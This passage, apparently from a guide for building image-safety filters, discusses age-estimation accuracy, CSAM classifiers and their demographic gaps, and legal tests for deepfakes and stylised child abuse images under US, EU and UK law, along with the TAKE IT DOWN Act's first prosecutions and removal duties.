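Newer algorithms are more accurate, but no single figure fully describes their performance. One NIST summary figure averages 26 mean errors, one for each sex at each of 13 ages. By that measure, an algorithm from the French company Idemia had errors of about 2.75 years on both application and border photographs in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. A tool can have a low average error and still be mediocre between 16 and 20. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reports that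 the rankings change with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the age limit. The brewery should therefore compare tools on faces of people near 18, at the size its customers will see.

NIST also reports results for "Challenge 25", a shop policy under which anyone who looks under 25 has to prove their age. Here a false positive is an underage person the software estimates to be 25 or older. In the brewery's filter, the same mistake would be a *miss*, because a positive there is a picture the filter flags, so anyone comparing the two has to swap the terms. In NIST's report of 15 May 2026, the German company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate under this policy, at 1.7%, plus or minus 1 point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

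Accuracy differs by sex, but which sex fares worse depends on the measure. In 2024 NIST found that errors were almost always larger for female faces. In the May 2026 report, however, an algorithm from Entrust wrongly rejected 12.8% of males and only 6.0% of females who were old enough. Both findings can be true because software can make larger errors in both directions for women and still reject more men if it tends to underestimate men's ages.

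Error also varies by region. In February 2026 an algorithm from the US company ROC had the lowest mean error for South Asian females, 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In May the Slovak company Innovatrics got its error for East African males and females below 3.5 years, the level at which NIST marks a result in yellow. These figures come from different algorithms, so they don't show how much any one tool's error varies between groups. But a gap of that size would matter, because by the bell-curve calculation a 20-year-old has a 26% chance of an estimate under 18 if the mean error is 2.5 years and a 32% chance if it is 3.5.

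Image quality is the other variable a builder has to check. NIST now reports errors by the number of pixels between the pupils in mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. This number is a convenient measure of how much detail a face contains. In a group picture, each face may have only a small fraction of the pixels it would have in a portrait. The brewery can test the effect by shrinking 200 portraits in steps and recording how the software's estimates and the panel's guesses change. If the software's estimates rise by three years at thumbnail size while the panel's guesses don't change, the filter shouldn't rely on the software for faces that small.

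### People who were never born

The acknowledgements in NIST's 2024 report indicate that the photographs in its tests come from US border, immigration and FBI files. They show real people, most facing a camera in a plain setting. Image generators, by contrast, produce invented people, who may be shown laughing in profile at a barbecue. *FATE*, Hanaoka's (2025) presentation on the NIST tests, covers the effects of head angle and resolution.

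When a tool tuned to estimate true age returns 19 for an invented face, the result means that real people who look like this are about 19 on average. That is useful evidence of apparent age if two conditions hold: viewers judge the age of such faces roughly correctly, and the generated face resembles the photographs on which the developer trained the tool. The second condition is less likely to hold. If a generator gives everyone unusually smooth skin, software that relies heavily on skin texture may estimate a lower age than viewers would, because viewers might pay more attention to the shape of the jaw.

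Ganel and colleagues' study gives a reason to expect such gaps. They compared human viewers with a large sample of age-estimation programs on photographs of real people. The programs had much the same biases as the viewers, but stronger, and they overestimated the ages of smiling faces by more than the viewers did. People in beer adverts often smile, so a program with that bias would judge the brewery's invented customers to be older than viewers do, and it would approve some pictures that a panel would reject. The programs in the study date from 2022 or earlier, so a company should check whether its own tool has the same bias.

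The check needs no date of birth. The brewery could generate 400 clothed portraits of people who look between 12 and 30, ask a panel about each one and run the software on the same pictures. A logistic curve can then convert the software's estimate, *a*, into a predicted share of viewers:

share who say "under 18" = 1 / (1 + exp(*b*(*a* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the estimate at which viewers split evenly, and *b* is how sharply opinion changes with each year of estimated age. Suppose the best fit is *m* = 20 and *b* = 0.5. When the software estimates 20, half of viewers would say "under 18", and when it estimates 18, 73% would. A filter that treated the software's estimate as the public's would then pass many pictures in which most viewers see a minor. The brewery should test the curve on portraits it didn't use for fitting, and refit it whenever the generator changes.

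A single curve corrects only the average gap. If the software is right about men but three years too high for women, the curve will be wrong for both, so the company should check the remaining errors for each group. Large gaps are a good reason to retrain the software on viewers' guesses, as DEX's developers did, instead of adjusting its output.

### Faces, bodies and groups

Software that estimates age from the face ignores height, build, posture and clothes, which viewers take into account. The face and the other cues can conflict. A generated man might have a boyish face, broad shoulders and grey hair. A mature face on a small body may be a generator error, or the picture may show an adult with a medical condition that affects growth. UK law addresses such conflicts through the "predominant impression", so apparent age has to be judged from the whole picture.

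A builder can measure how much the face and body each affect apparent age by showing separate groups of viewers the face alone, the body with the face covered, and the complete picture. If 20% say "under 18" for the face, 70% for the body and 60% for the complete picture, a face-based tool will badly underestimate how often viewers think the person looks under 18. The complete-picture answers should be the labels, and the other two sets help explain the software's mistakes. The builder should also check what the software does when it finds no face, because some programs return no estimate, and the surrounding code must not treat that as "adult".

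Pictures of several people produce more wrongful flags because one low estimate is enough to flag the whole picture. By the earlier calculation, a tool with a mean error of 3 years has a 3% chance of putting a 25-year-old under 18. If a picture shows five 25-year-olds and the errors are independent, the chance of flagging at least one is about 15%. For five 22-year-olds, it is 54%. A filter that works well on portraits could therefore reject about half of the brewery's barbecue pictures, but loosening it for groups would let through more pictures with one young-looking guest. The better remedy is to collect separate test pictures of groups and, in borderline cases, check each face a second time.

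### OpenAI's three groups

*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generation that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025, which could produce photorealistic pictures and transform ones that users uploaded. Its evaluation sorted images into three groups: photorealistic child, photorealistic adult, and not photorealistic. This grouping combines how old the person looks and whether the picture looks real in one label.

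Labels that combine realism and age suit the combined US test in section 2256 better than the two separate UK elements. Suppose a classifier trained on viewers' answers gives a portrait 0.3 for photorealistic child, 0.2 for photorealistic adult and 0.5 for not photorealistic. Half of viewers would find the portrait realistic, and 60% of those would see a child. The scores don't measure how old the person looks to the other half. If that half all see a child, 80% of viewers do in total, but the most likely label is still "not photorealistic".

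The three groups also leave out drawn children, whom some laws cover. A picture with both a child and an adult needs a rule that it be labeled according to the child. Two outputs, one for age and one for realism, would keep more information, though the company would also have to estimate the overlap.

Any check based on apparent age is likely to flag some adults who look young. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 system card for Sora, its video generator, that a classifier meant to stop uploads of realistic children might occasionally flag adults.

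### A classifier trained on confirmed cases

Age estimation is only one way to detect new CSAM. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, one of the two main approaches trains a classifier on material confirmed by a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports. The classifier learns the combined pattern of everything that led reviewers to confirm an image, so it never has to estimate an age.

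OpenAI offers a tool of this kind free to vetted organisations and published its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) on 16 November. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (ROOST, 2026) calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and has connected it to the classifier. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. The card covers photographs and AI-generated images and gives results by age, race and sex. OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

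Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on ordinary uploads, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. That would almost double precision, the share of flags that are correct. If the old tool's precision were 10%, the new one's would be about 19%, but the comparison doesn't establish the actual precision of either tool.

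Early users also reported their own results. At fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, a video company, one flagged case in four led to a ban. That rate doesn't measure precision, because a company may have good reasons not to ban someone over a correct flag. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

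None of these figures measures apparent age alone. When the classifier misses an image, it may have judged the person to be an adult, or it may have failed to recognise the sexual content. ROOST reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children. People rarely mistake small children for adults, so a shortage of training examples or a different kind of content seems a more likely cause than misjudged age.

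Separate outputs make such failures easier to trace. In July 2026 Thorn, a US child protection non-profit, added optional labels for nudity, "apparent maturity level" and sexual content to its detection product (Thorn, 2026). Thorn intends them to help reviewers put the most severe cases first, but labels like these could also show which element a classifier got wrong. A company can also test an age output on lawful portraits, which it can't do with a single combined score. However, separate outputs may describe different people. A beach photograph can contain a topless adult and a fully dressed child, so the software has to check that both labels apply to the same person.

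### Who bears the errors

*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out a large racial disparity in the card's results. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing a Black person, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. It was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an image tagged as showing a Black person. If the test images resemble real ones, Black children get considerably less protection.

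The cause is unknown. The training data may contain too few Black children, their images may be of lower quality, or the classifier may tend to classify them as older than they are. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, probably perform differently. They credit OpenAI for publishing the figure and argue that every supplier should investigate its own. No other supplier had published a comparable card, so their tools may be just as uneven.

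People make a similar mistake. In *The Essence of Innocence* (2014), Goff and colleagues showed mostly white students photographs of boys aged 10 to 17 along with descriptions of crimes. When the crime was a felony, the students overestimated the ages of Black boys by about four and a half years on average, enough to make a 14-year-old seem like an adult. The mention of a crime may have contributed, so the figure may not apply to ordinary portraits. But a panel with any such tendency would pass it on to a filter through its labels.

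Under an appearance-based test, the more faithfully a filter copies the public's impressions of age, the more of the public's prejudice it will reproduce. For a photograph of a real child, that is an error, because true age counts and the child is under 18 whatever viewers think. For an invented child, the statutory test does depend on an impression, and a lawyer could argue that an ordinary person's biases are part of being ordinary. Another could answer that a *reasonable* person doesn't add four years to someone's age because of their race. The wording of most of these statutes doesn't settle the point.

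A tool tuned to true age is useful here, despite its other faults, because birth dates don't contain viewers' prejudices. A company can run it alongside the model trained on viewers' guesses and flag a picture if either one indicates a minor. The software may have its own biases, so the company still needs to check both models' errors for each group.

The extra flags would mainly burden adults who look young. A 20-year-old may find a lawful portrait blocked repeatedly, while a 40-year-old never notices the filter. Adding a safety margin of some years protects more children but also blocks more young-looking adults. An appeal process that accepts proof of age would help real adults, and it should be easy to use and should delete the proof afterwards. It can't help someone who designs a fictional adult with a youthful face, because no document could prove the character's age. The designer can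 only ask for a second opinion from human viewers.

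## Measuring whether an image passes as real and shows an identifiable person

Suppose a rival brewer publishes a generated picture of Sam, the young-looking actor, enjoying its lager. The main questions are whether people would take the picture for a photograph and whether they would recognise Sam in it. Sam's apparent age hardly matters here, because Sam is a real person with a known date of birth. Laws on fakes of real people usually require both that the picture passes as real and that the person is recognisable, but the definitions of these conditions vary from law to law.

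### Three laws on fakes

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" online in certain circumstances. The definition has four elements:

- The picture is an intimate visual depiction, a category that covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct.
- It shows an identifiable individual.
- Somebody made it with software, AI or other technological means, which includes altering a real picture.
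- "When viewed as a whole by a reasonable person", it is "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

The lager picture isn't intimate, so the Act doesn't cover it, however convincing it is.

Further conditions concern facts that a filter can't detect. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person didn't consent to publication and hadn't voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting. They must also prove that what it shows isn't a matter of public concern, and that publication caused harm or was intended to. For a minor, they must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

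The Act makes it a crime to publish a forgery, so making one and keeping it isn't an offence. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that the statute doesn't define "publish" or "knowingly". It is therefore unclear whether an image generator publishes a picture by returning it to the user who asked for it.

The EU's AI Act defines a "deep fake" much more widely, as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A generated picture of Sam with the lager probably qualifies, and one of the rival's brewery with a longer queue outside might too. The Act doesn't ban deep fakes, but since 2 August 2026 it has required those who use AI professionally to disclose that such content is artificial, with a lighter duty for evidently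 artistic or satirical work. In December 2025 the European Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which proposed a common icon. The Commission planned a final version for mid-2026.

California's AB 2839, a 2024 law on election deepfakes, covered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It allowed parody only with a label at least as large as the largest other text. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advert, sued. The required label would have filled his video's whole screen. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck the law down under the First Amendment. The law failed because it restricted political speech based on its content and the judge thought the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections, not because of the reasonable-viewer wording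 itself.

| Law | Viewer | What the fake must resemble | Effect of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Reasonable person | An authentic intimate depiction of an identifiable individual | None stated |
| EU AI Act | "A person" | Existing people, objects, places, entities or events | Fulfils the duty to disclose |
| California AB 2839 (struck down) | Reasonable person | An authentic record, on listed election subjects | Made parody lawful |

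### What an AI-image detector measures

Companies can buy software that detects AI images, but its score is poorly suited to the realism element because it is evidence of how an image was made, not of how real it looks. Developers train these detectors to separate camera photographs from generated pictures using any difference that helps, including many that people cannot see. For example, a camera sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise, and the steps by which a generator enlarges an image can leave regular patterns in its finest details.

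In Microsoft's 2025 "Real or Not" study, people who took an online quiz correctly identified images as real or AI-generated about 62% of the time, while Microsoft reported that its own detector was right more than 95% of the time. The more a detector outperforms people, the worse it is as a substitute for a reasonable viewer, because it catches more fakes that people would take for real.

An AI detector can flag images that don't pass as real and miss images that do. Suppose the brewery makes 100 generated pictures of Sam and viewers take 60 of them for photographs. A perfect detector flags all 100, including the 40 that don't pass as real. Now suppose a skilled retoucher uses software to paste Sam's face into someone else's holiday photograph by hand, and everybody believes it. An AI detector may not flag the picture, but an intimate picture made the same way could be a digital forgery because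 the retoucher used software.

A filter also has less need to establish provenance under the Take It Down Act, because the Act has a parallel offence for authentic intimate images. An intimate picture that passes as real is either authentic or a forgery, and publishing it without consent can be a crime either way. The conditions differ slightly. For an authentic picture of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew or should have known that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained it. A forgery detector might help prosecutors choose the charge, which a filter doesn't have to do.

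### Asking people instead

The direct way to test whether generated pictures pass as real is to mix them with real photographs and ask people whether each one is real. The brewery could photograph Sam and 19 other consenting actors at a barbecue, then generate a matching picture of each. The two sets need the same framing, size and file compression. Otherwise viewers may learn, for example, that the grainy ones are real, and their answers wouldn't show how they would judge a picture on its own. Each viewer sees each actor only once, in either the photograph or the generated picture.

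Viewers should see the image under ordinary conditions, such as on a phone screen with no advice to zoom in. The instructions matter even more, because someone who knows that half the pictures are fake will look for flaws such as extra fingers, while someone who gets a picture from a colleague usually won't. The brewery could ask what the picture shows and where the viewer thinks it came from before asking whether it is a real photograph. It could also warn half the viewers in advance to measure how much suspicion changes the answers.

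As in the tests of apparent age, the experiment has to use pictures of clothed people. The results apply only partly to nude images, because a generator that is excellent at faces may be worse at bodies. Testing a random sample of a generator's output can also mislead, because people who publish fakes usually make several and pick the best. The experiment should therefore include pictures that a person has selected.

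### What recent experiments found

In the Microsoft study, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments. They did better with portraits than with landscapes, perhaps because people are practised at looking at faces. The participants chose to play a quiz about spotting fakes, so they were probably more alert than someone scrolling through a feed.

A larger experiment by Negar Kamali and colleagues, also from 2025, collected about 750,000 judgments from 50,444 participants on 450 generated images and 149 photographs. It varied how long each image stayed on screen, and participants were more accurate when they had more time. Accuracy also depended on how complex the scene was, what kinds of flaws the image had and whether a person had selected it, so there is no single rate at which a generator's images pass as real.

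In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People's average accuracy at telling real from fake was 55.5% across images, video, audio and text, and 53.2% for images alone. The 95% confidence interval for images ran from 42% to 65%, which includes chance.

Faces without a background can be harder still. In a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, 315 people correctly classified 48.2% of real and synthetic faces, and a separate group reached 59% after training and feedback. In a 2025 study of 664 people led by Katie Gray, participants with typical ability correctly identified only 31% of the synthetic faces, which rose to 51% after five minutes of training. The trained figures are less relevant to a legal test because an ordinary viewer hasn't had the training. In 2026 James Dunn and colleagues reported that typical viewers did little better than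 chance and that super-recognisers, people with exceptional memory for faces, did only modestly better.

Most of these faces did not belong to real people, but a digital forgery shows a real person, whom some viewers may know. In 2025 a team including Robin Kramer and Jeremy Tree tested whether participants could tell generated pictures of celebrities from real photographs. Participants struggled, and knowing the celebrity's face helped only to a limited extent.

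Nearly all these pictures came from generators older than those of late 2026, so the passing rates for current models may well be higher.

### What near-chance accuracy implies

Accuracy combines two numbers that a builder needs separately. Let *r* be the share of real photographs that viewers call real, and *f* the share of fakes that they call real. With equal numbers of each:

accuracy = (*r* + 1 − *f*) / 2, and therefore *r* − *f* = 2 × accuracy − 1

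An accuracy of 50% means that viewers call fakes real as often as they call photographs real. At 62%, they call photographs real more often, by 24 percentage points. At either accuracy, the share of fakes that pass depends on how readily viewers call any image real.

| Accuracy | Gap between photographs and fakes | Fakes that pass if viewers accept 80% of photographs | Fakes that pass if viewers accept 60% |
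|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 80% | 60% |
| 55% | 10 points | 70% | 50% |
| 62% | 24 points | 56% | 36% |
| 75% | 50 points | 30% | 10% |

At 62%, most fakes pass with a trusting audience, but only about a third do with a warier one.

"Indistinguishable" could refer to either quantity. On a comparative reading, a fake qualifies if viewers can't tell it from authentic pictures, so the gap must be near zero. On a belief reading, it qualifies if most viewers think it is real, so *f* must be high. If the public became so suspicious that it accepted only 30% of photographs and 30% of fakes as real, the fakes would be indistinguishable in the comparative sense, even though most people would doubt each one.

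The Take It Down Act doesn't define "indistinguishable", but it compares the fake with "an authentic visual depiction", which fits the comparative reading better. The federal CSAM definition uses the same word but tests belief, asking what an ordinary person "would conclude". A company that follows both statutes needs real photographs in its experiment, because without them it can calculate only *f*.

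Fakes can also pass as real more often than photographs do. Elizabeth Miller and colleagues found in 2023 that 124 white US adults judged 66% of AI-generated white faces to be human, but only 51% of real white faces. The viewers were responding to a difference between the two sets, but in the wrong direction. A forger should not escape liability because a fake looks more real than a photograph, so a sensible rule treats a fake as passing if viewers judge it real at least as often as they do real pictures.

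The average share of viewers fooled by a generator's pictures doesn't show whether a particular picture passes as real. If half of the pictures fool 90% of viewers and the other half fool 10%, the average is 50%, even though no picture fools close to half of its viewers. As with apparent age, the filter has to make a prediction for each picture, in this case the share of viewers who would think it is real.

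With a small panel, a company can also mistake a statistically insignificant difference for evidence that a fake is indistinguishable from a real photograph. Suppose 100 people judge a fake of Sam and 70% call it real, while another 100 judge the matching photograph and 80% call it real. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 22 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a gap of 20 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to between 6 and 14 points. The company should decide in advance how small a gap it will treat as no difference.

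### Labels, absurd scenes and mismatched bodies

An otherwise convincing image may carry the label "AI-generated" in one corner. Someone accused of publishing it could argue that a reasonable person viewing it "as a whole" would read the label and know the image isn't authentic. Victims can reasonably reply that the label doesn't undo the humiliation and that anybody can crop it out. But that reply concerns harm, which the Act treats as a separate element, and the Act's literal wording tends to favour the publisher.

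The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* reports that a federal judge issued a warrant in June 2026 to seize the domains CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. The judge found probable cause to believe that people were using the domains to violate the Act, even though both names label the pictures as fake. This is indirect evidence about labels rather than a ruling on them, because probable cause is a low standard and a site's name doesn't travel with a downloaded picture. The announcement also paraphrases the offence as publishing forgeries that "appear to depict" someone, which is looser than the statute's "indistinguishable", so builders should work from the statute.

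A refusal policy can avoid the problem by ignoring labels on sexual fakes of real people. EU disclosure rules require a label, so a filter for them has to judge the picture as if it had no label, then check whether a label is present and clear.

An absurd scene, such as Sam pouring a pint on the Moon, might have perfect lighting and skin, but nobody would think it happened. The picture is arguably distinguishable from an authentic one because its content gives it away. But the Act could also be read as concerning visual quality, since otherwise a forger could escape it by adding something impossible to the background. The first reading seems to fit the words "as a whole" better, at least when the impossibility is obvious to any stranger. It is much weaker when only people who know the victim would find the scene implausible. Panels should say both whether the picture looks like a photograph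 and whether they think the scene took place, so that the company can apply either reading.

The quality of a fake can also vary within the picture. Peter Beck, reporting for Court Watch on the first prosecutions, describes an Ohio woman who received sexual images made to look like her. She could tell something was wrong because the images looked glossy and mismatched, and the body wasn't like her own. A reasonable stranger wouldn't know what her body looks like, so that difference shouldn't count against the resemblance, but the gloss and the mismatch might, because a stranger could see them too.

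Suppose 90% of viewers accept Sam's face as real when they see it alone, but 40% accept the whole picture. The statute concerns the whole picture, so the relevant figure is 40%. A tool that crops faces before scoring them would give the wrong figure, although it could still help identify the person.

It also isn't always clear whether "the whole" is a sequence or a single frame. Prosecutors in New York allege that one defendant, Arturo Hernandez, published albums in which ordinary pictures of women morph into sexual ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Nobody who watches a clothed portrait turn into a nude would mistake the sequence for an authentic recording, but a single frame near the end might easily pass as real. A filter should score individual frames as well as the sequence, since a viewer can pause on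 a frame or copy it.

### Who is identifiable

Under the Act, an identifiable individual is someone who appears "in whole or in part" and whose "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" the publisher displays in connection with the picture. The text gives a unique birthmark as an example, and a distinctive tattoo very probably counts too, so cropping out the head doesn't necessarily make a picture anonymous.

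A setting is less clearly an identifying characteristic. If the only clue is Sam's kitchen, it is a characteristic of a room rather than of Sam. However, the characteristic must appear "in connection with" the depiction, and that phrase may cover material outside the depiction itself. An ordinary portrait of Sam posted beside a headless fake could arguably supply the missing face. A caption naming Sam would identify Sam to everyone who reads it, though it is less clear that a name is a "characteristic".

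The Act doesn't specify who must be able to identify the person. The reasonable person judges whether the picture looks authentic, but a stranger can't recognise a private individual. Recognition by friends, colleagues or relatives must be enough in at least some cases, because a law that required recognition by the public would protect celebrities and hardly anyone else, which can't be what Congress intended.

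A common approach is to check pictures for well-known people, as Google's "celebrity" category does. That check would miss some of Hernandez's alleged victims, who numbered about 50 and included women who weren't public figures. For a generator that edits uploads, a better check is to compare the face in the output with the face in the uploaded photograph. Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. A close match indicates that the output still shows the person in the upload, and the company doesn't need to know the person's name. When a user types only a description, the evidence is a name in the prompt or a resemblance to somebody the software already recognises.

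Tattoos and birthmarks need a separate test, because face software ignores them. The brewery could ask volunteers with tattoos for permission to generate clothed pictures of them with their faces covered, then mix these with pictures of strangers and show them to people who know the volunteers. If those people pick out the right person far more often than chance, the generator preserves identity without a face. The brewery should also get consent for the comparison data and delete it afterwards, since a database of faces and body marks is itself a privacy risk.

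### The first prosecutions

James Strahler, the man who had sent the Ohio woman the images, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images and had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September. The sentence also covers cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act's maximum for a forgery of an adult is two years, so most of the 15 must be for the other counts.

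The New York prosecutors charged Hernandez and another man, Cornelius Shannon, in May. They allege that Shannon published at least 360 albums of deepfakes of about 90 women, and Hernandez about 113. Both are presumed innocent.

None of these cases has produced a contested ruling on "indistinguishable". Because of Strahler's plea, no jury had to decide whether glossy, mismatched images met the test. Until a jury does, a company can't calibrate its realism threshold against verdicts, and it should keep its panel's data in case a court reads the test more strictly or loosely than the company did.

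### Removal requests

The Act also requires platforms that host users' content to act on removal requests, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026. A platform has 48 hours after a valid request to remove the picture and any known identical copies (FTC, 2026). The request must contain a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it isn't consensual.

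This duty applies to an "intimate visual depiction", and the section that creates it doesn't repeat the condition that a fake be indistinguishable from a real image. Read literally, the section may require a platform to remove an obvious fake even if publishing it would not be a crime. FTC guidance for businesses fits that reading, since it describes digital forgeries as digitally created or altered images and doesn't mention whether they would fool anyone. A platform therefore takes a legal risk if it rejects a removal request because its realism model gave the image a low score. The safer design leaves realism out of removal decisions and uses it only where the criminal definition matters.

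So far the FTC has mostly relied on warnings, and it doesn't appear to have sued anyone under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Digital Watch's *FTC begins TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement* reports that the agency wrote to 15 large platforms before enforcement began. The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude. It objected that the companies had no process for removal requests, an objection that didn't depend on how realistic the results were. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which invites complaints about platforms that miss the removal deadline.

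Critics expect platforms to remove far too much. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, Jess Miers calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The incentives support part of that argument. A violation can cost a platform $53,088, while the Act shields it from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. If a platform thought a request had only a 1% chance of being valid, refusing it would still carry an expected penalty of about $530, assuming the FTC pursued every violation and won the maximum. Removing the picture costs almost nothing, whereas reviewing the request properly takes staff time. The Act also gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to contest its removal.

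Supporters can reply that the duty is narrower than this suggests. It covers only intimate pictures of identifiable people, so a politician can't properly use it against an unflattering but fully clothed deepfake. The FTC can act only when a platform fails to "reasonably comply". The FTC's guidance is that platforms should tell people why they have not removed something, which implies that some refusals are legitimate. The deadline is short because an intimate picture can spread widely within days.

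The reply works well for political satire, because a reviewer can quickly see that a picture isn't intimate and reject the request. It works less well for lawful adult material, because a false complaint about a performer's own consensual video may look exactly like a true one, and reviewers can't use a nudity classifier or a realism score to distinguish them. Platforms can reduce the damage by keeping a copy in restricted storage where the law allows it, telling the uploader about the complaint, and restoring the video if the performer confirms consent.

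## Cartoons, anime and other stylised images

An obvious cartoon can't be a digital forgery, because no reasonable person would take it for an authentic picture. Under laws on sexual images of children, however, a picture that doesn't look like a photograph is often still covered by a different offence, which may have quite different conditions. Filter builders therefore have to decide what counts as a drawing before choosing which rule to apply.

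### Three routes in UK law

A stylised image is a drawing, cartoon, anime picture or rendering that doesn't look like a photograph. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, such an image can't be a pseudo-photograph. If nobody made it from a photograph, possessing it is an offence under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* (2009) only if it is a *prohibited image* of a child. A prohibited image meets three conditions:

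- It is pornographic, in the same sense as in the law on extreme pornography.
- It shows content from a statutory list, which covers certain sexual acts and images that focus on intimate parts of a child's body.
- It is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

The child can be imaginary, and the "predominant impression" rule for pseudo-photographs also applies. In *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) advises its lawyers that the third condition is a single concept, with "grossly offensive" and "disgusting" as examples of an obscene character. On that reading, a reviewer needs one question for that condition instead of three.

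A pseudo-photograph only has to be indecent, which is a much lower bar. A third category covers images derived from photographs, which look like drawings but which the law treats as photographs. The maximum sentences for photographic images date from 2000, according to *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making*.

| | Pseudo-photograph | Image derived from a photograph | Prohibited image |
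|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a photograph | Yes | No | No |
| Made from a photograph | Doesn't matter | Yes | No |
| Figure gives the impression of a child | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content | Indecent | Indecent | Pornographic, obscene and on the list |
| Conduct covered | Making, distributing, possessing | Making, distributing, possessing | Possessing |
| Maximum sentence | 10 years, or 5 for simple possession | 10 years, or 5 for simple possession | 3 years |

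The law on prohibited images has the same exemption for classified films as the law on extreme pornography. It covers only video works with a classification certificate, so a certified anime film is exempt but a printed manga with the same scenes isn't. The manga's best protection is its story, because the rule that a series of images can provide context also applies to prohibited images.

### When there is a photograph behind the drawing

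Section 7 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 defines a photograph to include "a tracing or other image" derived from all or part of a photograph. The definition depends on the image's provenance, so if two artists make identical drawings, one by tracing a photograph and the other from imagination, only the traced drawing counts as a photograph.

Parliament added this rule in 2008, partly to deal with cartoons and computer-generated images. *Picture perfect*, in Solicitors Journal, pointed out that the words "derived from" seemed to exclude those images, since many are not based on a photograph. The offence of possessing a prohibited image followed in 2009.

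The source photograph doesn't have to be indecent or show a child. Section 7 applies the impression rule to the derived image, so an artist who traces a photograph of an adult but draws a child has made a picture that counts as showing a child. Indecency is a separate element.

Before this rule existed, magistrates in Bristol convicted a man who had taped part of one photograph over another so that it swung like a hinge. Neither photograph was illegal by itself. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the Divisional Court overturned the conviction because the taped object did not "appear to be a photograph". According to Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo photograph*, a photocopy of it might have qualified, even though anyone could see that it wasn't a genuine photograph. On that view, the UK test is whether something looks like a photograph, not whether viewers believe the scene took place.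 The man might lose his appeal today, since the rule on derived images covers combinations of photographs.

The most important recent example is the prosecution of Hugh Nelson, a man from Bolton who used 3D modelling software with an AI face-transfer feature to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. Customers sent him the photographs. The results looked like cartoons and weren't realistic enough to be pseudo-photographs, according to Rackham (2025), in *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, an account from Greater Manchester Police. Officers felt that charging Nelson only over prohibited images would be a disservice to the victims, so they agreed criteria with prosecutors:

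1. If the police could follow a real photograph through to the finished image, they treated the image as an indecent photograph.
2. They did the same if they had no source photograph but chat messages or other digital traces showed that there had been one.
3. They judged the remaining images by appearance. Those that looked like photographs counted as indecent photographs, and the rest as prohibited images.

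The police classified as indecent photographs 1,807 images that Nelson had made and 119 that he had distributed in chats. Another 1,391 remained prohibited images because they had no traceable source. An image classifier could not have sorted the images this way, because the main evidence was in the chat records.

Rackham seems to overstate the result in calling it a landmark ruling that is now case law. Nelson pleaded guilty to all 16 charges, according to CPS's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*, so no court had to resolve a dispute over whether his renderings were "derived from" photographs. The police reading fits the statute's words well, but another defendant could still contest it. Nelson's sentence of 18 years, with six more on extended licence, does not indicate how seriously courts regard cartoon-style images, because he had also encouraged the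 rape of children.

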